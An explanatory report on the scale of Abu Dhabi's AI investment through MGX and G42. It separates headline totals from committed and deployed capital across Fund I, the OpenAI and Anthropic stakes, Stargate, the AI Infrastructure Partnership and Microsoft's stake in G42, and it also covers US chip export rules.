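# The scale of UAE sovereign AI investment through MGX and G42

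## What are MGX and G42, and what does the $100 billion target measure?

MGX is an investment firm that Abu Dhabi set up in March 2024 to invest in AI model developers, chips and data centres. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud computing company, is one of its two founding partners. Press coverage links the two firms to a $100 billion target, a $49 billion fund and a $122 billion funding round. These figures measure different things, and most are a poor guide to how much Abu Dhabi has spent.

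Abu Dhabi is the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and has most of the federation's oil. Its government has put surplus oil income into state investment funds for decades. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority spreads its money across world markets. Mubadala, MGX's other founding partner, also buys large stakes in individual companies. It has $385 billion, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). Abu Dhabi also has AI exposure outside MGX. Two other investors from the emirate, the International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, bought into Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2022, as Fortune (2026) noted, and SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI.

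### The two companies

G42 was already central to the UAE's AI plans when MGX was created. It had a partnership with OpenAI and had discussed raising money for an OpenAI chip venture. It was also withdrawing from China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that G42 would invest in the US and other Western markets instead, to ease American worries about its ties to Beijing.

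G42's ownership is less clear. A Bloomberg story of 11 March 2024, carried by The Edge Malaysia, described G42 as part of a $1.5 trillion empire controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president. Microsoft has held a minority stake since 2024. Bloomberg gave no breakdown of the shares, so we can't reliably divide G42 into state, ruling-family and foreign money. It is safer to say that a senior member of the government controls the company.

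He also chairs MGX. Abu Dhabi conceived the firm in 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council formally established it. Abu Dhabi announced the firm on 11 March 2024. Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, became vice chairman. The other founding directors were Jassem Al Zaabi, vice chairman of the UAE central bank; Peng Xiao of G42; and Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who left Mubadala's direct investments business to run MGX. Martin Edelman has since joined them at board meetings.

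The founding plan had three areas: AI infrastructure, semiconductors, and "core technologies and applications", meaning AI models and the software built on them. The official list now also includes life sciences, robotics and "tech-enabled services", which could include almost any kind of company.

Mubadala and G42 kept their existing investments rather than transferring them to MGX, and the plan was for new capital from Abu Dhabi's government to fund MGX's first deals. MGX's early investments are therefore clearly sovereign, whether or not G42's count as sovereign too.

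### Terms for money

Articles about these firms often switch from one measure of money to another. The figures in the examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund | An investment fund that a state owns | Mubadala; the Kuwait Investment Authority |
| State-owned investor | The wider class that the data firm Global SWF uses: sovereign wealth funds plus public pension funds and, in its asset totals, central banks | A civil servants' pension fund belongs here but is not a sovereign wealth fund |
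| Assets under management | The current value of everything a firm manages | A firm buys shares for $10 billion and they double: it now manages $20 billion |
| Committed capital | Money that investors have promised to a fund, paid in or not | A pension fund signs for $1 billion and pays $200 million in the first year: $1 billion is committed |
| Deployed capital | Money that a firm has paid for an asset | The fund spends $150 million of that on a chip company: $150 million is deployed |
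| Headline total | The full size of a round, venture or deal | Ten investors fill a $5 billion round, and one of them pays $100 million |
| Equity and debt | The owners' own money, and the money they borrow on top | A $10 billion data centre with $3 billion from its owners and $7 billion from banks |
| Enterprise value | The value of a whole business including its net debt | Buyers pay $6 billion for the shares of a firm that owes $4 billion: enterprise value is $10 billion |
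| Unrealised gain | A rise in the value of a holding that the owner has not sold | Shares bought for $1 billion now trade at $3 billion: the unrealised gain is $2 billion |

### The $100 billion target

The $100 billion figure comes from unnamed sources. On the day MGX launched, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Targets $100 Billion AUM for AI Investment Firm* (2024) attributed it to "people familiar with the matter", not to the official announcement. They expected MGX to be able to pass $100 billion in assets under management "in a few years".

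So the target was for the size of MGX's portfolio at some future date, rather than a budget. MGX can reach it by investing government money, managing other people's money, or holding shares that rise in value. It could also take over assets that Mubadala or G42 already own, since Bloomberg's sources said only that those portfolios would stay where they were "for now". Such a transfer would add billions to MGX's total without increasing the UAE's.

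In February 2026, almost two years after the launch, Bloomberg still described MGX as racing toward the target.

Some accounts also give a yearly pace of up to $10 billion, and one outlet has put it at $100 billion. The higher figure can't be right, because MGX would have reached its target within twelve months unless its investments collapsed, and it had not done so after twenty-three. The outlet seems to have dropped a decimal point or confused the yearly pace with the target. A pace of $10 billion a year is possible. It would mean spending about $27 billion between the launch and the end of November 2026, and taking ten years to spend $100 billion, so MGX would need outside money or rising prices to reach its target in "a few years". But Bloomberg's report on MGX's founding contains no annual figure, so $10 billion a year is best treated as unconfirmed.

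### MGX Fund I

The firmest figure for MGX is the size of its first fund for outside investors. MGX announced on 1 July 2026 that MGX Fund I had raised $49 billion, against a target of $45 billion. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* uses the word "raised", but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* uses the more exact word "commitments". Investors in such a fund normally commit an amount and pay it in instalments as the manager finds deals. The $49 billion is therefore the most that Fund I can call on from them, and it has probably spent less.

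The fund had closed some weeks before the announcement. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 June that it had raised nearly $50 billion and that MGX was already spending the money. By July the fund had invested in 14 companies, but MGX did not give the total it had paid.

Dina listed regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and large institutions as sources of the fund's money, and presented the fund as a break with the past because Abu Dhabi tapped outsiders "instead of writing cheques from the state". That contrast seems too strong, since sovereign wealth funds also invest state money. MGX's statement, which The National quoted, mentioned institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, but did not name them or give the amount from each region.

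"Regional sovereign wealth funds" might mean the Saudi, Qatari or Kuwaiti funds, or Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Most of the $49 billion could have come from Abu Dhabi's own institutions, or from outside the UAE if North American pension funds were the main investors. It's fair to call Fund I state-run, because MGX manages it and Abu Dhabi officials fill most of MGX's board. But it's a mistake to count the full $49 billion as UAE sovereign investment, and nobody outside the firm can say how much to exclude.

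Not all of it is going into AI, either. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East named six of the 14 companies: OpenAI, SpaceX, the data-centre operators Khazna and Vantage, TikTok, and Binance. Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. MGX put $2 billion into it in 2025, one of the few MGX investments with a public price. If all of that came from Fund I, it equals 4% of the fund's commitments. The TikTok holding is a stake in the joint venture that keeps the app running in the US. TikTok uses AI to choose which videos people see, but so does every large social network, and a definition of AI investment that included TikTok would include most of the technology industry. SpaceX is a mixed case because it includes xAI as well as rocket and satellite businesses.

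### The financial centre's $100 billion

In September 2026, Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) published a second $100 billion figure that is easy to confuse with the first. ADGM is the emirate's financial centre, with its own regulator and courts, and MGX is licensed there. In the opening summary of its results for the first half of the year, ADGM said that $100 billion in AI-focused capital "is now deployed from ADGM". Further down in the same release, it described more than $100 billion as "now held by entities established in the financial centre".

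Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, pointed out that the two claims are not equivalent, since deployed money has bought something and held money may not have been invested yet. Dina also estimated that MGX's $49 billion Fund I makes up roughly half of the total. This is a sensible inference, but ADGM published no breakdown and said only that MGX "anchored" the concentration. If the estimate is right, "deployed" is very probably wrong, because the $49 billion consisted of commitments when MGX announced it in July, and MGX is unlikely to have spent all of it by September.

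The category is also loose. ADGM's passage on AI capital mentions RIQ, a platform that had signed a memorandum of understanding with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Dina took this as a sign of how broadly ADGM applies the label. RIQ may only be an illustration that adds little or nothing to the total, but readers can't check this without a method from ADGM. The figure covers every institution in the zone, so it is not evidence that MGX has reached its own target.

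### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX owns part of three rival developers of frontier AI models. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), these stakes gave the UAE more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state. One of the three, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, initially ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but later changed its position.

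| Developer | Round | Headline total | MGX's role | MGX's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025, at a $300 billion valuation | $40 billion | Investor | Not public |
| OpenAI | 2026, at an $852 billion valuation | $122 billion | Co-lead | Not public |
| Anthropic | Series G, February 2026, at a $380 billion valuation | $30 billion | Co-lead | Not public; reported talks over "hundreds of millions" |
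| Anthropic | Series H, May 2026, at a $965 billion valuation | $65 billion | Investor | Not public |
| Anthropic | Stock market listing, November 2026, at $83 a share | $93.5 billion | Bought more shares | Not public |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Series E, 2026 | $20 billion | Investor | Not public |

The last column is the one that matters for the size of UAE investment, and it is nearly empty. The headline totals of the five 2026 deals add up to about $330 billion, nearly seven times investors' total commitments to Fund I, so MGX can have paid only a small part of that sum. Its role as a co-lead doesn't show how much it invested either. A co-lead usually helps set the terms and takes one of the larger portions, but the role carries no fixed share. Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic* reported that in Anthropic's February round, MGX ranked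 behind two lead investors, Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the American firm Coatue.

The table is also incomplete. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, called the $122 billion round MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, which implies six purchases in all. Soon after MGX invested in it, xAI merged with SpaceX. The merger had taken place by the time MGX's board met in late February, according to Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026* (2026). SpaceX has since gone public.

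Other MGX deals have the same gap. MGX and the private equity firm Silver Lake bought 51% of Altera, a maker of reprogrammable chips, at a valuation of $8.7 billion. That stake comes to about $4.4 billion, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office did not say how the two buyers split it. MGX co-led a $1 billion round for the data company Databricks and joined a later one of $5 billion. It has also backed Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, in rounds of $2.1 billion and $5 billion. Its data-centre ventures, including Stargate, the AI Infrastructure Partnership and Aligned Data Centers, have even larger headline totals.

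US rules require a company that goes public to name its main owners, generally those with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. At the May valuation, 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $48 billion. MGX's stake is probably smaller than that, so the rule may well not cover it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, states that the co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that an independent trust elects a majority of the board. An outside investor such as MGX therefore gets a share of Anthropic's value but very little control over the company.

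### One stake, three numbers

Anthropic is the best example of how much the measures can differ. On 10 February 2026, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars to a round that Anthropic then expected to exceed $20 billion. The round raised $30 billion. MENA Tech noted that MGX's contribution was still unknown after the announcement. If MGX invested the amount under discussion, it provided at most about 3% of the total.

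Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake, a figure Varghese repeated. The holding makes MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic partners, according to a Chinese report, 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026).

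A February investment of a few hundred million dollars, the amount suggested by the reported talks, can't account for most of MGX's $20 billion gain over nine months. Even $900 million would have had to grow more than twentyfold, which would have raised Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion to almost $9 trillion. MGX also owned Anthropic shares before February and bought more in May and at the listing, and it may have paid more in February than the talks suggested.

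We can't work out what MGX spent from the gain, either. MGX would have made the same gain on its Anthropic shares by paying $20 billion for a stake now worth $40 billion or $5 billion for a stake now worth $25 billion. MGX's spokesperson said only that buying across several rounds had kept the average entry valuation attractive.

A $20 billion rise in the value of the Anthropic stake counts towards the $100 billion target for assets under management as much as $20 billion of new cash from Abu Dhabi's government would, so a fifth of the target could have come from the stock market. A fall in the share price also reduces the total. On 20 November the shares closed at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That was a one-day fall of 8.5%, which cut the value of a stake worth at least $20 billion by $1.7 billion or more.

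## How much has MGX put into Stargate and the AI Infrastructure Partnership?

How much MGX itself has invested is as hard to establish for its data-centre ventures as for its funding rounds. Stargate, the $500 billion American venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank, never began operating as a joint company, and there is no good evidence that MGX paid anything into it. The AI Infrastructure Partnership, which hopes to invest $100 billion, completed its first purchase, Aligned Data Centers, in July 2026. MGX paid part of the price, probably several billion dollars.

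### The plan for Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. The venture would build data centres for OpenAI in the US. It would start with $100 billion and had a goal of $500 billion over four years, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's announcement, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted, named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the "initial equity funders". (Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi, is a separate project.)

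Part of the first $100 billion would come from outside lenders rather than the four companies, and SoftBank would be responsible for raising that debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* Axios also described Oracle and MGX as "having contributed" equity but gave no amount, and later reporting suggests that MGX had only promised the money at that point.

### $7 billion together, or $7 billion each?

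The day after the launch, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, according to The Information. OpenAI would effectively hold 40% of the venture, and Altman's comments implied the same share for SoftBank. Business Recorder's *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19bn to Stargate AI data center* noted that neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

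Reports of MGX's share differ. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics, citing The Information, wrote that Oracle and MGX were expected to invest "a combined $7bn". *Stargate update*, a post on an investors' forum that cites a Bloomberg story, and *The Stargate Project*, an unofficial database by Data Center Observer, put the figure at $7 billion each. Both versions include the same $19 billion figures, so one version is very probably a misreading.

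We can test them against the 40% stakes:

| Version | Total equity from the four | Share that $19 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion together | $45 billion | 42% |
| $7 billion each | $52 billion | 37% |

Neither version gives OpenAI exactly 40%, which would require total equity of $47.5 billion. The "together" version is $2.5 billion short, a gap smaller investors could have filled. The "each" version is already $4.5 billion over, and every extra investor would push OpenAI further below 40%. Data Center Dynamics also calculated that $55 billion of the first $100 billion remained to be found, which implies the four were putting in $45 billion.

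So "together" is the much better reading, though the test isn't conclusive, because partners in a venture can receive shares for things other than cash. If that reading is right, MGX planned to contribute less than $7 billion. An equal split with Oracle would make its contribution $3.5 billion, or 0.7% of the headline $500 billion.

Even this amount was not settled. Three weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank was considering project finance, which oil and gas companies use for pipelines. In project finance, the owners put in a small amount and borrow the rest against the project's expected income. *SoftBank weighs debt-heavy financing in US$500b AI push* (The Edge Malaysia, 2025) describes one scenario in which the four partners would provide only about 10% of the cost. Bank-style loans, which must be repaid first, might cover 70%. The other 20% would come from investors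 who are paid after the banks but before the owners.

Ten per cent of $500 billion is $50 billion, close to the $45 billion the four had reportedly promised in January. The January figures may have been roughly what the partners expected to pay for the whole programme. If the 10% applied only to the first $100 billion, the four would have owed $10 billion at that stage. At the January proportions, Oracle and MGX's combined share would have been about $1.6 billion. Bloomberg's sources said nobody had made any decisions.

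### What became of the venture

In June 2025, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that Stargate "isn't formed yet", according to Asianet Newsable. CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* quoted her as saying on the same call that it was "still in formation". Oracle was one of the four named funders, so her remarks are strong evidence that the partners had not yet set up the company meant to receive their equity.

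In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that there was still no binding agreement on the roles of Oracle or MGX, according to a summary by The Decoder, a German AI news site. OpenAI and SoftBank had committed $18 billion each (not $19 billion), but the venture had not completed a deal for a single data centre, and its near-term plan had shrunk to one small site in Ohio. OpenAI and SoftBank said they were moving "at hyperscale speed".

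That same month, Benzinga wrote that the venture "has raised about $50 billion from its founding partners", including MGX. This is hard to reconcile with the Journal's finding. The figure matches Bloomberg's 10% scenario from February, so it may be an old plan misreported as completed fundraising.

In *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), published on 22 July, OpenAI had begun to use the name Stargate for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which covers its deals with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. OpenAI said it now expected to exceed the $500 billion commitment. It did not mention MGX, but referred to "international investments in U.S. infrastructure", which could include Emirati money. In a September statement on SoftBank's website, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more Stargate sites.

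In February 2026, The Information reported that the joint company had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres, citing three people involved in what it called a "shelved idea". OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The three companies had argued over who would control the sites. OpenAI then tried to build its own sites, but lenders wouldn't finance a company with such heavy losses, so it went back to Oracle and SoftBank for separate two-way deals. By April the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture. OpenAI responded that Stargate is an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware.

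It would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI's data centres don't exist. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running OpenAI's workloads in July 2025. OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts of capacity in the US, three years early. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) But other companies are paying for the buildings:

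- At Abilene, JPMorgan provided most of the debt, in two loans totalling $9.6 billion, and the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash, according to a report that Siegler quoted.
- For a campus in Michigan, the equity comes from the developer Related Digital and funds affiliated with Blackstone, as Oracle (2026) stated in June.
- In Ohio, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August 2026 on a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own. The chipmaker Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the project and buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

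None of these accounts names MGX as a funder. It could still hold a small or indirect stake in one of the sites, which a private investor doesn't have to announce. On the public evidence, though, MGX has paid nothing into the Stargate joint venture, and including $7 billion in a table of UAE investments would count a plan that the partners seem to have dropped.

MGX has invested in two companies involved in Stargate. It owns part of OpenAI, which rents the sites, and a minority stake in Vantage Data Centers, an operator that The Information described as central to the project. Some of the money for the Vantage stake may have come from Fund I. Neither investment is a contribution to the venture that Trump announced.

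### How $30 billion of equity becomes $100 billion

The AI Infrastructure Partnership is older than Stargate and is doing better. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, announced it on 17 September 2024 with Microsoft, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an infrastructure investor that BlackRock owns (BlackRock, 2024). The partnership buys and builds data centres and the power supplies they need.

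The AI Infrastructure Partnership's headline total is also $100 billion. Its founders would seek $30 billion of equity "over time", which could support up to $100 billion of investment with debt included, according to the founding announcement as carried by TipRanks.

In deals of this kind, investors usually pay in the money they have committed as the managers find data centres to buy or build, as with Fund I. That money becomes the equity, or the owners' share of the price. The company that holds the data centre then borrows the rest and repays the lenders from its tenants' rent. The partnership's plan implies that $30 billion of equity would support about $70 billion of loans.

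So MGX and the other investors in the partnership were to provide at most $30 billion of the $100 billion. That $30 billion is also a target, and MGX is one of many contributors to it.

After the launch, the Kuwait Investment Authority became the first investor outside the founding group to make a large financial commitment, according to BlackRock. Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's government, followed, and Elon Musk's xAI has also joined as a backer. Nvidia began as a technical adviser, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), which advised Temasek, now lists it among the founders. The partnership is a poor measure of Emirati spending because part of its equity is sovereign money from Kuwait and Singapore, and much of the rest may come from BlackRock's clients.

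The partnership held its initial closing, when a fund accepts its first group of investors, in October 2025. BlackRock disclosed on its January 2026 earnings call that the partnership had raised $12.5 billion. Bloomberg reported the figure on 15 January, according to PYMNTS's *BlackRock Says AI Partnership Raises $12.5 Billion Toward $30 Billion Goal*. After sixteen months, the partnership had raised 42% of its equity target. At the planned ratio of debt to equity, the $12.5 billion would support about $42 billion of investment.

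No newer total seems to be public, and in July 2026 the partnership still described $30 billion as its "initial target". MGX's share of the $12.5 billion isn't public either. "Raised" probably means committed here, since the partnership had not yet completed a purchase and spent nothing on acquisitions in 2024 or 2025.

### The purchase of Aligned Data Centers

The partnership's first deal was also MGX's largest known data-centre purchase. On 15 October 2025 a group of investors agreed to buy Aligned, a Texas company that develops data centres across the US and Latin America. The sellers were funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie, which first invested in Aligned in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025). The buyers hoped to finish in the first half of 2026, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) noted, but completed the purchase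 on 21 July.

Aligned Data Centers (2026) named the AI Infrastructure Partnership, MGX and GIP as the buyers in its closing announcement. Together they bought 100% of the equity, at an enterprise value of about $40 billion. Aligned has 51 campuses with more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, a figure that includes planned sites. The buyers also committed $5 billion on top of the purchase price to fund new construction.

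MGX paid less than the $40 billion enterprise value of Aligned. Enterprise value includes a company's debt, and data-centre companies borrow heavily. Aligned, for example, has raised $1.18 billion in a single sale of asset-backed debt. The buyers may also have borrowed part of the purchase price, and MGX shared the remaining cost with two other buyers.

The best evidence on MGX's share is a report by The Information, written before the deal closed, that MGX would be Aligned's biggest shareholder. Its only source is an unnamed person familiar with the sale. If the report is correct and the three named buyers each count as one shareholder, MGX must own more than a third, since it has the largest of three stakes. The announcement doesn't give Aligned's debt, so the table below uses three possible levels.

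| Debt as a share of the $40 billion | Buyers' own money | MGX's cost if it owns a third | MGX's cost if it owns half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $12 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| 30% | $28 billion | $9.3 billion | $14 billion |

The top row uses the partnership's planned ratio of debt to equity, which the buyers may not have followed for Aligned. These are rough guesses. A cost of $4 billion to $14 billion would make Aligned one of MGX's biggest investments, but would be only 10% to 35% of the headline figure. A third of the expansion money would add about $1.7 billion once the buyers pay it in.

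News reports disagree about who led the purchase. Bloomberg's headline attributed it to BlackRock's GIP, while The Information reported that MGX led it. Both could be right, because leading a purchase, like co-leading a funding round, doesn't imply a fixed share.

MGX's investment could also be counted twice, because MGX is a founder of the partnership and also bought its own stake in Aligned. It bought that stake "alongside" the partnership, according to its lawyers in Skadden's *MGX and Consortium Close Acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). Suppose, using invented percentages, that MGX owns 40% of Aligned directly, the partnership owns 30%, and MGX supplied a fifth of the partnership's money. MGX would then have paid for its own 40% plus a fifth of the partnership's 30%, or 46% of the equity. Adding MGX's direct stake to the partnership's whole stake would wrongly give 70%. It's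 also unclear whether MGX's direct stake belongs to Fund I. If it does, outside investors paid for some of it.

MGX's contribution to the next deal could be even harder to work out. In September 2026 the partnership and IFM Investors, an Australian firm, were in exclusive talks to buy the Asia Pacific data centres of Stack Infrastructure, which Blue Owl owns. *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected a valuation of up to $25 billion. Despite that title, MGX is involved in the bid as an investor in the partnership. If the sale goes through on those terms, the two bidders will split whatever they don't borrow, and MGX will have paid part of the partnership's share.

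## What was Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, and which way does the money flow?

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion to buy part of G42, which brought American money into an Emirati company, whereas MGX's deals mostly send Emirati money abroad. Microsoft's investment therefore doesn't belong in a total of UAE sovereign spending. Neither does the rest of the $15.2 billion that Microsoft plans to spend in the UAE by the end of 2029. G42's largest project is Stargate UAE, a data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi with an estimated cost of $30 billion. Some of that is very probably Emirati money, but there seems to be no public breakdown of who pays.

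### The deal of April 2024

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. Microsoft didn't give the size of the stake, so we can't calculate G42's implied value. A 5% stake would value the company at $30 billion, while a 15% stake would value it at $10 billion.

G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential technology to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure's customers pay for what they use, so G42 has presumably been paying Microsoft since then. The amount isn't public, and such payments are running costs rather than investments. But they help explain the deal, which gave Microsoft a large customer as well as a shareholding. The think tank CSIS, in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, saw the investment as part of Microsoft's plan to lead in AI cloud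 infrastructure worldwide.

The two companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund to improve developers' AI skills in the UAE and the wider region. Microsoft didn't say how much either company would provide, so it would be a mistake to add the fund to the $1.5 billion investment and credit Microsoft with $2.5 billion. Microsoft's breakdown of its UAE spending, published nineteen months later, didn't list the fund separately.

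### The conditions, and G42's ties to China

Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding contract with each other, called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they wrote in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, the physical security of their sites, export controls, data protection and checks on who their customers are.

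China was a large part of the background to the deal, though Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention it. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that G42 had already begun removing Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese investments under American pressure. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that selling its holdings in companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, helped make way for Microsoft's investment. These steps were reported as commitments by G42 but not published as terms of the deal.

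American suspicions of G42 have often involved Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had built close business relationships with Huawei and other companies associated with the Chinese military. According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), the Financial Times reported in October 2025 on a 2022 US intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, and that China had then used it to improve two types of missile. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory".

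The assessment doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't judge who is right. It also dates from before G42 sold its Chinese holdings, so it is weak evidence of how the company behaves now. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* noted that the Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but later supported its partnership with Microsoft. Officials may have decided that G42 was less of a risk tied to Microsoft than tied to Huawei.

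A G42 spokesperson said in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) that the company had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely. According to CSIS, Emirati officials also claimed that the country was "decoupling" from China in AI while keeping wider economic ties. That decoupling is incomplete, though the evidence for this does not implicate G42 itself. Reuters reported that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still had a presence in the UAE, and a source told the agency that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China through several countries, including the UAE.

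### Microsoft's $15.2 billion

In November 2025, Microsoft included its $1.5 billion stake in G42 in an investment total of $15.2 billion for 2023 to 2029. The company said, "This is not money raised in the UAE." Microsoft's rounded figures are below.

| Microsoft's spending in the UAE | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 (planned) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in G42 | $1.5 billion | – | $1.5 billion |
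| Capital spending on data centres | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Running costs | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Total | $7.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $15.2 billion |

The $1.5 billion stake is about a tenth of Microsoft's $15.2 billion total, which already includes it. Two-thirds of the total is for data centres that Microsoft uses for its own cloud business. Some of this money probably doesn't stay in the UAE, because Microsoft fills the data centres with chips from Nvidia, another American company. Microsoft didn't separate the cost of chips from the cost of construction.

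More than half of the total was still only planned when Microsoft published it, and even the $7.3 billion included an estimate for the last two months of 2025.

### Which chips can the UAE buy?

Microsoft's data centres need advanced chips for AI, and until July 2026 the company needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to ship those chips to the UAE. It was one of the few companies to get such licences under President Biden. Those licences let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip that Microsoft uses as a unit because newer chips are more powerful. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400, which raised the total computing power allowed to almost four times the earlier amount.

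G42 had to wait longer. In October 2025 the administration had left it out of a deal to supply Nvidia chips to a small set of companies, Semafor reported. Approval for 35,000 chips followed in November, but only a first batch had arrived before July 2026, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026).

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department removed most of these obstacles. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets UAE government agencies receive AI chips without a licence, along with eight American companies operating in the country, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. State-owned companies don't qualify automatically. MGX still needs licences, although the department intends to "favorably review" applications that involve it.

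G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 can also import chips without a licence until their approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they haven't become US companies by then, they will have to apply again. Leber and colleagues noted that Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If that happens, most of what G42 spends from its own funds will no longer be UAE money, even if the data centres stay in Abu Dhabi.

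Leber and colleagues argued that under the rule, the US gave up control over the UAE's computing power without getting new security commitments in return. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pointed to reported worries about technology reaching China. She also pointed to a conflict of interest, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that doesn't belong to any multilateral export control regime. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate", according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

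Leber and colleagues had warned that Chinese companies could rent computing power in the UAE remotely, because the old limits were written into export licences that no longer applied. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly addresses this concern. It requires a licence, anywhere in the world, for advanced chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The July rule stated that its approvals don't override controls of this kind, so the requirement should cover G42 and Microsoft too. The November rule also added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but not for the UAE, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

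In late 2026, American policy is much more favourable to the UAE than it was when Microsoft bought its stake in G42. Microsoft's right to import chips has no expiry date, while G42's could lapse within months.

### What G42 is building in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. G42 would build it on a 10-square-mile site and operate it with American companies. Its computing power would be reserved for large US cloud providers and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

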